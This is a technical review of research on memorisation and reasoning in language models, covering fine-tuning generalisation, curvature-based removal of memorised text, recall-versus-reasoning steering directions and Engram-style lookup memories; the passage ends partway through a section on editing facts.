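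The effect of fine-tuning on reasoning also depends on how long training lasts. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on about 20,000 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass, the model was better at maths but had gained little in coding and science, and it was worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise. But when training continued for eight passes, scores outside maths often dipped and then rose above their starting point. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3%.

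As in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, repetition helped when the number of updates was the same. Training on about 2,500 problems eight times gave 59.9% on the science questions, while training on 20,000 problems once gave 46.8%. But sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered accuracy even on maths, and a model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse when trained on the same data that helped the larger model.

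What the model repeats also matters. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight model on long reasoning traces from a simple arithmetic game, and its science score rose to 53.0%. Training it on short human-written maths solutions of mixed quality lowered the score to 38.4%. The game contains no science, so the model must have carried over something about how to work through problems, such as trying an approach and going back when it fails.

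Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems, using the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, but the methods used different amounts of computation, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the design of the reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still starts from the premise that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that handle both images and text, but filters the training data to narrow the gap. The choice of method therefore influences how much a model memorises, but much of the difference that Chu and colleagues reported may come from the data and the length of training.

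### When memorising was harmless, helpful or harmful

The effect of memorising depended on what the model stored and on how the test differed from the training data.

| What the model stored | Conditions | Effect on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong labels | A clear rule covers the other examples, and the network is large enough | Almost none (Du and colleagues) |
| Correct labels for rare cases | Similar cases come up again | Helpful (Feldman and Zhang) |
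| Correct answers to logic puzzles | New puzzles follow the same rules | Accuracy rose along with memorisation (Xie, Huang and colleagues) |
| Long reasoning traces, word for word | Many passes over few examples | Accuracy rose, then levelled off or fell (Kopiczko and colleagues) |
| Particular worked solutions | Many passes at a high learning rate | None on the standard test, a small loss when prompts or question types changed (Ruan and colleagues) |
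| A fixed set of move names | The test changes the names | Near-total failure (Lin and colleagues) |
| Wrong labels throughout | No correct examples to learn from | Harmful for GPT-4o-mini, though Llama 3 8B still improved (Xie, Huang and colleagues) |

Only the second row comes from experiments that removed the memorised examples and measured the loss. In the third and fourth rows, memorisation and accuracy rose together, so memorising may have been a side effect of training that improved accuracy for other reasons.

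In the largest failure, Lin and colleagues' model solved the same Sokoban puzzles as before and failed only because it used the wrong names for its moves, so the failure did not depend on the number of reasoning steps. On harder puzzles, with a larger grid and two boxes, varying the names did not help the model trained on answers alone, which scored 19% without the variation and 9% with it. Adding written reasoning to the varied names raised the score to 40%. The model therefore seems to struggle with longer problems more because it never learned a method that extends to them than because of the vocabulary it memorised.

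## Separating recall from reasoning inside a trained model

One way to test whether a model's memories affect its reasoning is to remove the parts it uses to recite training data and check whether it can still reason. Comparing models that have memorised different amounts can't settle the question, because they usually differ in other ways too. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried the removal test on language models and an image classifier in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured loss curvature to find which combinations of weights, rather than which neurons, to remove.

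### Why memorised examples look flat on average

Changing the weights of a trained network slightly will usually raise its loss, but how much depends on the direction of the change, meaning which weights move and by how much relative to each other. Curvature describes this sensitivity. Near the point where training has settled:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

For a single memorised example, the loss curves very sharply along some directions in weight space. The network gets that example right only because certain weights have nearly the right values, so a small change to them ruins the answer. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed measuring how strongly a network has memorised an image by the curvature of the loss with respect to the image, not the weights. They checked this measure against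 Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. *REMIND* (2026) uses a related measure to distinguish text that a language model remembers from text that it has forgotten or never trained on.

Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many examples, which makes memorisation appear as low curvature rather than high. Suppose one direction in the weights affects a grammatical rule that all 1,000 training passages use, and another affects a single memorised passage. The second direction may have high curvature on its own passage, but averaging over all 1,000 makes it small.

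| Direction | Passages affected | Curvature for each of those | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical rule | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| One memorised passage | 1 | 200 | 0.2 |

The second direction is 100 times as curved as the first for the memorised passage, but only a tenth as curved when averaged over all the passages. A network memorises many passages, but their sharp directions mostly differ, so the average has no strongly curved direction for memorisation. Curvature does add up for rules that many passages share, because those passages are curved along the same directions.

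### How the edit works

Measuring average curvature directly is impractical. A block of weights with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs contains a million weights, and a full description of its curvature needs a number for every pair of them, or a trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, an estimate of the average curvature. A records which inputs to the block tend to be active together, and G records the same for the gradients at its outputs, which measure how much the loss would change if each output changed. ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, A and G have a million entries each, so the approximation needs two million numbers instead of a trillion.

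It also splits the weights into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's curvature is the product of its two patterns' values. For example, if two input patterns have the values 4 and 1, and two output patterns have the values 3 and 0.5, the four components have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5.

For the language model OLMo-2 7B, the edit had four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the inputs and gradients for the chosen blocks of weights.
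2. Calculate A and G, and find the main patterns in each.
3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, ranked by curvature.
4. Keep the top components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature can discard most of the components. In the small example, the total curvature is 17.5 and the first component accounts for 69% of it, so the edit would discard the other three.

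The researchers edited only three of the model's 32 layers, all near the end. The edit needs no further training and no list of passages to forget, but the researchers used passages they knew the model had memorised to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove.

### Removing memorised labels and text

The image network gives the clearest test of whether the edit removes memorisation, because the researchers chose what it had to memorise. They trained it on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, although its training data did not include the true labels for those images. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

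The stored labels had therefore kept the network from outputting answers it could already compute, much as in Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks. An otherwise similar network trained without planted labels scored 77.2% on held-out images, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the planted labels. Some of the gain may come from simplifying the network in general, because keeping only the top 5% of components, ranked by weight size alone, raised held-out accuracy to 67.8%.

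To test verbatim memory in OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues collected passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word and famous quotations it could complete. They compared the curvature edit with the ranking by weight size and with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to turn off.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
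|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Size of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Most of the quotations survived BalancedSubnet, whose list did not include them. The curvature edit suppressed them much more effectively, which suggests that it removed something that different memorised texts share. But ranking components by weight size worked almost as well, so these results do not show that curvature is essential for text. The curvature edit had a larger advantage in a smaller model with about 1 billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived it and 39.6% survived the edit based on weight size.

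All three methods made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%. It also missed some memorised text, since the edited model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution, though it could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. One possible reason is that text that appears very often in training gets more curvature, so the edit doesn't remove it.

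*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) examined how the small model GPT-Neo-125m starts and continues reciting 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it can reproduce exactly. It found a circuit of 141 connections that could start recitation and one of 14 that could keep it going. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitation that had already begun, cutting the share of correct next tokens from 97% to about 13%. The smaller circuit had much less effect on whether recitation started.

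The same circuits stopped recitation of computer code and web pages, but they were worse at causing it in those kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls access to text stored more widely across the network. If so, a model can stop reciting a passage that it still stores. The boundaries of the circuits are uncertain, because the circuits worked poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from carefully matched sentences.

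### What the edited model could still do

After suppressing recitation in OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on a wide range of other tasks. These included open-book questions, where the prompt includes a text with the answer, and closed-book questions, where the model has to rely on facts stored in its weights.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
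| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's activations before the edit partly predicted this order. Performance tended to drop more on tasks that strongly activated the flat components, such as simple sums, when the edit removed those components.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the pattern. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems only from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%. BalancedSubnet also stopped the model from reciting nearly all of the training passages on its list, so the model's arithmetic probably doesn't depend on those particular passages. It seems to depend on other narrowly used weights, which the curvature edit removes along with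 the memorised passages.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar separation in a Qwen maths model. Altering certain layers affected the model's performance on leaked test questions but left its accuracy on an unleaked test at 70%.

The scores for logical reasoning are harder to interpret, because a model can get many of these questions right by guessing. On a test of formal fallacies, where guessing gives 50%, the edited model's accuracy was 52%, down from 54% before the edit. It kept 96% of its original score but only half of its advantage over guessing. On true-or-false expressions, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250.

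Even there, a right answer doesn't always mean better reasoning. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edit corrected the model's answer for the expression "False or not (True) and False", but the edited model made two mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer. It grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false.

If memorised material interfered especially with hard reasoning, removing it should help more on longer problems. In one set of puzzles, the model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. With three objects, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.8% after the removal. With five it stayed at 40.4%, and with seven it fell from 32.8% to 30.4%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the benefit grows with the number of objects.

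The researchers edited only three layers, which they chose because editing them suppressed recitation. Logical reasoning might rely mostly on other layers, in which case it would survive almost any change to these three. Removing the same number of random components from the same layers would help to show how much the result depends on the removed components having low curvature.

### Why arithmetic suffered

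Merullo and colleagues illustrate the damage to arithmetic with a problem about sheep. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and it wrote the sum as 20 + 80 + 160, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The original model wrote the same steps and got the total right.

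The edited model's answers did not always match the original model's so closely, but other results also suggest that it is weakest at calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy in maths fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. Accuracy on a task that involves counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

A small drop in the reliability of each calculation can make a model look much worse at reasoning. After the edit, the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K. If each problem needed three calculations and nothing else had changed, a 13% drop in the reliability of each calculation would explain that loss. The model could do much of the logic without the narrowly used weights but needed them for arithmetic, and a hard problem that requires both can fail because of an error in either.

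Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why sums depend on these weights:

- **Memorised sums.** A model of this size may have stored the answers to many small sums, or rules of thumb that apply only to certain ranges of numbers, like those that Nikankin and colleagues found.
- **A precise method that the model rarely uses.** The removed weights may contain an accurate general procedure for calculation, perhaps one like the circle-based addition in the grokking experiments.

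The second explanation is possible because low average curvature shows only that a component seldom matters. If one token in a thousand completes a sum, a circuit that could add any two numbers would affect as small a share of the text as the memorised passage in the first table, and could look just as flat. Wang and colleagues' score for monosemantic neurons also can't distinguish a memorised passage from a rare but general feature. Measuring curvature on text full of sums would probably move arithmetic up the ranking, even though the model would do it the same way.

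*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation. It scored the tokens in models' written reasoning for signs of memorisation, and the scores were higher for applied maths and formula calculations than for counting or capitalising words.

The edited model also lost rare facts more than common ones. It answered questions about each country's largest city about as well as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The ordering of facts by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, this pattern fits Feldman's account that a model has to memorise rare cases individually. Removing weights that few examples use therefore risks removing useful knowledge along with recitation.

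*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the researchers' company, Goodfire, relates the edit to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that AI agents might improve if they had less knowledge and kept only a "cognitive core". The edited model is partial evidence that such a core can survive without much of the memory, but it did not improve overall. Its average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that includes the logic puzzles, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The open-book results are more encouraging, because they suggest a model can still use facts it has lost if something else supplies them.

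Goodfire describes the method as immature and sometimes heavy-handed. Merullo and colleagues add that memorised text may return after further training, and that their estimates of the lowest curvatures may be unreliable. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to add information rather than remove it, writing into low-curvature directions to disturb general abilities as little as possible. The arithmetic results suggest that such edits should also be tested on narrow skills.

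Each component that the edit removes can involve many neurons, and the same neuron may contribute to both removed and kept components, so none of this shows that monosemantic neurons are the source of the problem.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong and colleagues looked for the division between recall and reasoning in a model's activations instead of its weights. They used the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For each question, they recorded this list at the last token before the model began its answer. They then compared the averages for two sets of questions:

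direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

The reasoning set included school maths problems in several languages, and the memory set included factual questions and Chinese humanities exams. Questions from MMLU-Pro went into one set or the other according to GPT-4o's grades.

To steer a model, they added a multiple of this direction while the model processed a question:

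new activations = old activations + α × direction

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 2) for memory questions. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). If a new question produces (2, 2), steering with an α of 0.5 changes that to (3, 1.5), which is closer to the reasoning average. A negative α would move it towards the memory average.

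The direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions in all four models tested. Steering the models further towards reasoning on reasoning questions, and further towards memory on memory questions, generally raised accuracy on both sets.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% to 33.5% | 49.0% to 53.1% | 41.1% to 48.3% | 33.4% to 35.6% |
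| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% to 44.7% | 61.9% to 63.5% | 37.5% to 50.1% | 29.2% to 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% to 21.7% | 35.1% to 36.2% | 37.8% to 43.6% | 30.1% to 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% to 16.5% | 11.5% to 12.3% | 19.4% to 25.0% | 19.2% to 20.1% |

Hong and colleagues decided when the models should recall and when they should reason. They chose the sign of α according to the set each question came from, and tuned its size on separate validation questions. Most of the gains outside MMLU-Pro were small.

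Some of the improvement may come from the form of the answers. Hong and colleagues measured 11.5% for OLMo 2 7B on GSM8K before steering, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5%. This large gap suggests that Hong and colleagues' testing conditions lowered the scores. They allowed only 200 tokens per answer, for example, so steering could have helped by making the models finish sooner.

Another of their experiments is less impressive than it looks. They picked 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had got wrong and whose activations fell on the opposite side from GPT-4o's grade. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0% to 21%. But a score of 0% could not fall, and random guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would give about 10%.

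### Type of question or mode of thinking

The direction might separate maths questions from general-knowledge questions, regardless of how the model answers them. The grading instructions for GPT-4o make this a serious possibility, because they added 0.5 to a question's reasoning score if it contained numbers or percentages, and 0.3 for each calculation. One example in the instructions was a legal question described as needing several steps of reasoning, but it scored only 0.35, which put it in the memory set. Position along the direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's grades (0.84 in Llama 3 8B), but this could partly be because the direction detects numbers.

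Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates recall from reasoning across subjects, languages and question formats. They also found that programming tasks fall near the boundary, which they attribute to programming needing both. But a direction that only detects question type might also put programming tasks there, because they resemble neither school maths nor trivia.

Hong and colleagues' best evidence compares two tests with the same type of question. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K and produces 50 versions of each, changing the numbers and other details. Steering away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on these variants than on the original problems, and a little steering in that direction slightly improved the original scores. They suspect contamination, in which case the models could recall some of the original answers but had to work out the new ones. Question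 type can't easily explain the difference. But if the models were less sure of the variants to begin with, almost any disturbance might have harmed those answers more. Steering by the same amount in random directions would test for that.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated part of the study with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. A single direction correctly sorted 99.75% of 400 questions into maths and factual recall. However, a simple classifier that used only the words in each question sorted 96% correctly. In an earlier version of the comparison, prompt length alone correctly sorted 96.5%, because the maths problems were longer. Matching the lengths reduced that figure to about 65%.

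The replication therefore confirms that the direction exists but not that it represents reasoning, since most of the separation could be obtained from the wording. Nabi did not test steering, so the result doesn't contradict the accuracy gains that Hong and colleagues got from it.

Nabi then compared the model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. A direction recalculated for that version still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly, but it was about 63 degrees away from the original on average. Someone else had trained the second version, so other differences between the two may have contributed.

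This matters for a training method that relies on the direction not changing during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction once, before reinforcement learning, and then gave extra reward to novel answers on the reasoning side. With Qwen3 4B, accuracy on the maths test MATH500 reached 83.0%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 79.5% for the best rival method on that test. The direction was evidently useful for training on maths, but one that mainly represented mathematical style might be useful too, so the gain doesn't show what the direction represents.

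*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written reasoning helped language models answer factual questions, most of which needed only one stored fact. A question's complexity was a poor guide to how much the reasoning helped, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. These results raise a different difficulty for the idea that recall and reasoning are opposed modes, because if reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact, moving the model towards reasoning need not move it away from recall.

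The two main studies also classify mathematics differently. Hong and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to define the reasoning end of their direction. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights associated with recitation, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about a third, while accuracy on many logic puzzles barely changed. School maths problems need both a plan and correct sums, so they depend heavily on both reasoning and memory and have no obvious place on a single scale between the two.

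## Language models with a separate memory

Merullo and colleagues looked for the boundary between recall and reasoning in a trained model. Other researchers design models with such a boundary by adding a table of stored entries alongside the ordinary layers. If recall takes up capacity that an ordinary model could use for reasoning, adding this table should improve both recall and reasoning.

The capacity in question is layers, because a step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary models waste their early layers reconstructing things they could look up. They borrow an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had a model describe what its activations represented at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales".

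| Layer | What the activations at "Wales" represented |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

Any step that depends on knowing who the phrase refers to cannot begin before layer 7, which leaves 24 layers in a 30-layer network. The first six layers can do other work in the meantime, so the delay matters mainly when steps depend on one another in a chain. The delay comes from retrieving stored facts, and would occur even if those facts never interfered with reasoning.

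### More storage through experts

Before Cheng and colleagues' work, the standard way to add storage without adding computation per token was the mixture-of-experts design, which OLMoE uses. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts gives the model more weights to store information in, but each token still uses only a few experts.

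In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found that extra experts mostly improved memorisation. They trained models on invented phone books and measured the largest book each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The size of that book depended on the model's total number of weights, including those not used for a given token. One model that used 42 million weights per token did better than an ordinary model with ten times as many. They also trained models to find the shortest path through networks of 50 points. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy on new networks depended on how many weights the model used per token.

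Models trained on real text showed the same split. Accuracy on factual questions followed the total number of weights, while accuracy on maths and common-sense questions depended more on the number in use. Among models that predicted text equally well, mixture-of-experts models did better on facts and about as well on reasoning, so the split doesn't show that the added storage harmed reasoning. The larger mixture-of-experts models had a wider gap between their accuracy on maths problems from the training data and their accuracy on new ones, which suggests more memorising. But the gap can widen without any loss of accuracy on new problems, if accuracy on the training problems rises.

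In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts grew, accuracy on trivia questions kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems sometimes peaked and then fell, even though the models were still getting better at predicting text. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed this difference.

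Nakamura and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that reasoning needs more training data per weight than recall does. Reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per weight, or about 6 billion weights for 125 billion tokens. Changing the learning rate or the starting weights produced a similar gap between recall and reasoning, so the effect isn't limited to models with experts. The two studies also classify tasks differently. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, as memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as reasoning.

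### How Engram looks things up

Experts still have to compute their answers. Engram, the memory that Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, retrieves entries directly by the words in the text. For each token, it works as follows:

1. It treats variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
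2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" (if each word is one token).
3. It hashes each sequence, which means turning it into a row number by a fixed calculation. There are nearly a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, so many have to share a row. Engram therefore uses eight different calculations for each length, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in the others.
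4. It joins the 16 retrieved entries into one list of numbers.
5. A gate decides how much of the result to use, by comparing it with the model's current activations.
6. The model adds the gated result to its residual stream and carries on as usual.

Training adjusts the entries in the tables along with the model's other weights. The entries for a phrase are the same wherever it occurs, so the gate has to deal with ambiguous phrases and with rows that unrelated phrases share. Its value lies between 0 and 1:

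gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the list of current activations, k is a list calculated from the retrieved entries, and d is the length of each list, 2,560 in the main experiment. The model first rescales both lists to a standard size, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Leaving aside any learned scaling, the gate equals σ(50.6 × similarity), where a similarity of 1 means that the lists point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The gate lets through 99% of the retrieved information at a similarity of only 0.1, half at 0, and 1% at −0.1.

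The gate opened most at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the lookup at "Wales" doesn't include "Diana", so the model may still need some computation to connect the title with the person.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the entries before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor that ran the model. This slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

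### The same weights in experts or in a table

To test whether the table helps, Cheng and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model that had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. In the Engram version, they reduced the experts available to the router from 72 to 55 per layer and used the 5.7 billion weights this saved for memory tables in layers 2 and 15. Both versions trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third version had a larger memory of 18.5 billion weights, which made the whole model bigger.

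| Test | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
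| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

At equal size, the gains were 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 3.7 on ARC-Challenge and 2.4 on MATH. The gain on MMLU was 3.0 points according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives it as 3.4, which is the gain on a revised version called MMLU-Redux.

The Engram version did better on all 27 tests, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance, although a difference of a point or two on any one test could be. It improved less on the two tests of recalled facts than on BIG-Bench Hard. This makes sense if the swap didn't increase how much the model could store in total, since the experts it replaced had also been storing facts. The results also count against a simple version of the idea that dedicated storage impairs reasoning, because the model with more dedicated storage scored better on reasoning tests.

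Too much memory would presumably hurt, because a table can't carry out a computation that depends on context. To find the best balance, Cheng and colleagues trained smaller models, with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, and varied how they split the weights not used for a given token between experts and memory. Loss was lowest with about 75–80% of these weights in experts and 20–25% in memory. In the larger model, this split reduced loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Even with only about 40% in experts, the models did about as well as with experts alone.

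The split that gives the lowest loss may not be the best one for reasoning. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 51 billion weights in a similar memory and 125 billion elsewhere. The Qwen team found that the best split for loss was different from the best split for test accuracy, and that enlarging the memory kept lowering the loss after accuracy had levelled off. Cheng and colleagues' larger memory also brought no gain on MATH, which they attributed to too little training.

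DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has 196 billion weights in its memory and 552 billion elsewhere. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the memory is in layers 2 and 15, as in the original experiment. The model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so its better scores can't show how much the memory contributes.

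### Whether the table frees layers for reasoning

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to extra effective depth, meaning that the memory does work that would otherwise take up early layers. As evidence, they used the logit lens and found that the Engram models' predictions came close to their final form in earlier layers than the baseline's did. They also compared the two networks' activations on the same inputs and found that those at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the baseline.

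That comparison used the activations at the last token of names, where a table of short phrases should help most. It is good evidence that the Engram model forms its representation of a name at an earlier layer, but it doesn't show that the later layers are then used for reasoning. If predictions settle early, the later layers may just do less useful computation.

In a 12-layer model, a single memory worked best in layer 2 and became less useful the deeper the researchers placed it. This gives some further support to the idea that the memory replaces work done by early layers. But a late memory also has fewer layers after it to use what it retrieves, so the same result could arise even if the memory saved no depth.

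The closest test of dependent steps was variable tracking, in which a model follows a chain of assignments (B equals A, C equals B) through a long text. Cheng and colleagues took the baseline and an earlier copy of the Engram model that had the same loss, and gave both the same extra training on long texts. The Engram model then scored 87.2% and the baseline 77.0%. They attribute their gains on long texts mainly to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. If the table handles neighbouring words, attention can concentrate on distant ones. The improvement could therefore come from better searching rather than extra depth, and a single score can't show whether it grows with the length of the chain.

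*Lngram* (2026), which describes a related memory, also concludes that lookup lets a model form deeper representations earlier. The measurements so far support this for recognising names and phrases, but the effect on reasoning is inferred from higher test scores. A more direct test would compare models with and without the memory on questions that require one to four dependent steps. If the layers freed by lookup explain the higher scores, Engram's advantage should grow with the number of steps, at least until there are too many for either model.

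### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the memory in a trained Engram model without changing anything else. The model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions, with the largest loss on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found a similar contrast, though with much smaller losses, when they removed narrowly used weights.

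The researchers warn that the model never ran without its memory during training. Switching the memory off can therefore disrupt the remaining layers in ways unrelated to missing facts, especially on tasks that mix several abilities. For this reason they concentrated on the two extremes, factual recall and reading comprehension, so the test provides little evidence about reasoning.

The large factual loss from silencing the table is compatible with the small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA over the experts-only model. Silencing shows where this model stores its facts, while the comparison shows how many more questions it can answer because it has a table. A model can store most of its facts in a table and still answer only a few more questions correctly than one that stores them in experts.

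### When memory hurts scientific reasoning

Bi, Chen and colleagues found in *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (August 2026) that an Engram-style memory can also make answers worse. They added this kind of memory to two existing models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, and trained it on biology problems about laboratory protocols and chemistry problems that required the models to analyse, edit or improve molecules.

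Bi and colleagues found that memory raised scores by 4.71 points on chemistry problems where the original model's reasoning had been faulty. They also grouped problems by how much the original model's answers varied between attempts. In this grouping, memory lowered chemistry scores by 4.45 and 3.81 points but raised biology scores by 2.09 and 1.82. They suggest that memory can supply a missing scientific association, but can also introduce a misleading shortcut that disrupts reasoning the model would otherwise get right.

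The effect also depended on the model and the task. This table compares models fine-tuned on the subject with and without the added memory:

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B, without memory | Qwen2.5 7B, with memory | Qwen3 8B, without memory | Qwen3 8B, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting errors in a protocol | 57% | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| Putting its steps in order | 30% | 24% | 39% | 40% |
| Answering questions about it | 55% | 55% | 60% | 39% |
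| Editing molecules | 48% | 46% | 56% | 50% |

The drops from 30% to 24% and from 60% to 39% are much larger than the variation between repeated tests, but the differences in molecule editing are not. The repeats used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

No single position for the memory suited every task. In Qwen2.5, the memory worked best in late layers for spotting errors and in middle layers for answering questions, but the model ordered the steps best without it. Bi and colleagues then built a router that uses features of the question to decide whether to switch the memory on. The router did better than switching the memory on at random equally often, so the benefit came from choosing suitable questions. They tuned the router separately for each task and model, so it is less certain to work on other kinds of question.

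These models learned to work without a memory before they received one, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had one throughout training. Some of the interference may come from adding the memory late. The results still show that retrieving stored information can make an answer worse and the gate doesn't always prevent this.

### Edited facts in questions with several steps

A separate memory also lets researchers change what a model knows without changing the layers that process that knowledge. In *EngramEdit* (October 2026), Cai, Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could reason with facts changed this way. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, a language model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in a memory indexed by short sequences of tokens. Unlike Engram, LongCat-Flash-Lite mixes the retrieved entries into the input before the first layer.

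To change a fact, their method first has the model write several rewordings of it. It then works out how the memory's output would have to change for the model to give the new answer to every rewording. Finally, it spreads that change over the relevant entries, making smaller changes to those the model often uses for other text.

After 2,000 edits to one collection of facts, the model preferred the new answer for 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen rewordings. Without the generated rewordings, the figure for unseen rewordings was only 75.0%. About 2% of the unseen rewordings triggered none of the edited entries, and these accounted for half of the failures. A fact in such a memory is tied to particular words, so the model can use it in a new sentence only if some of those words recur.

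To test reasoning, Cai and colleagues used 3,000 questions that each combine two to four facts. In one, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen. They counted a question as correct if the model answered at least one wording of it correctly.

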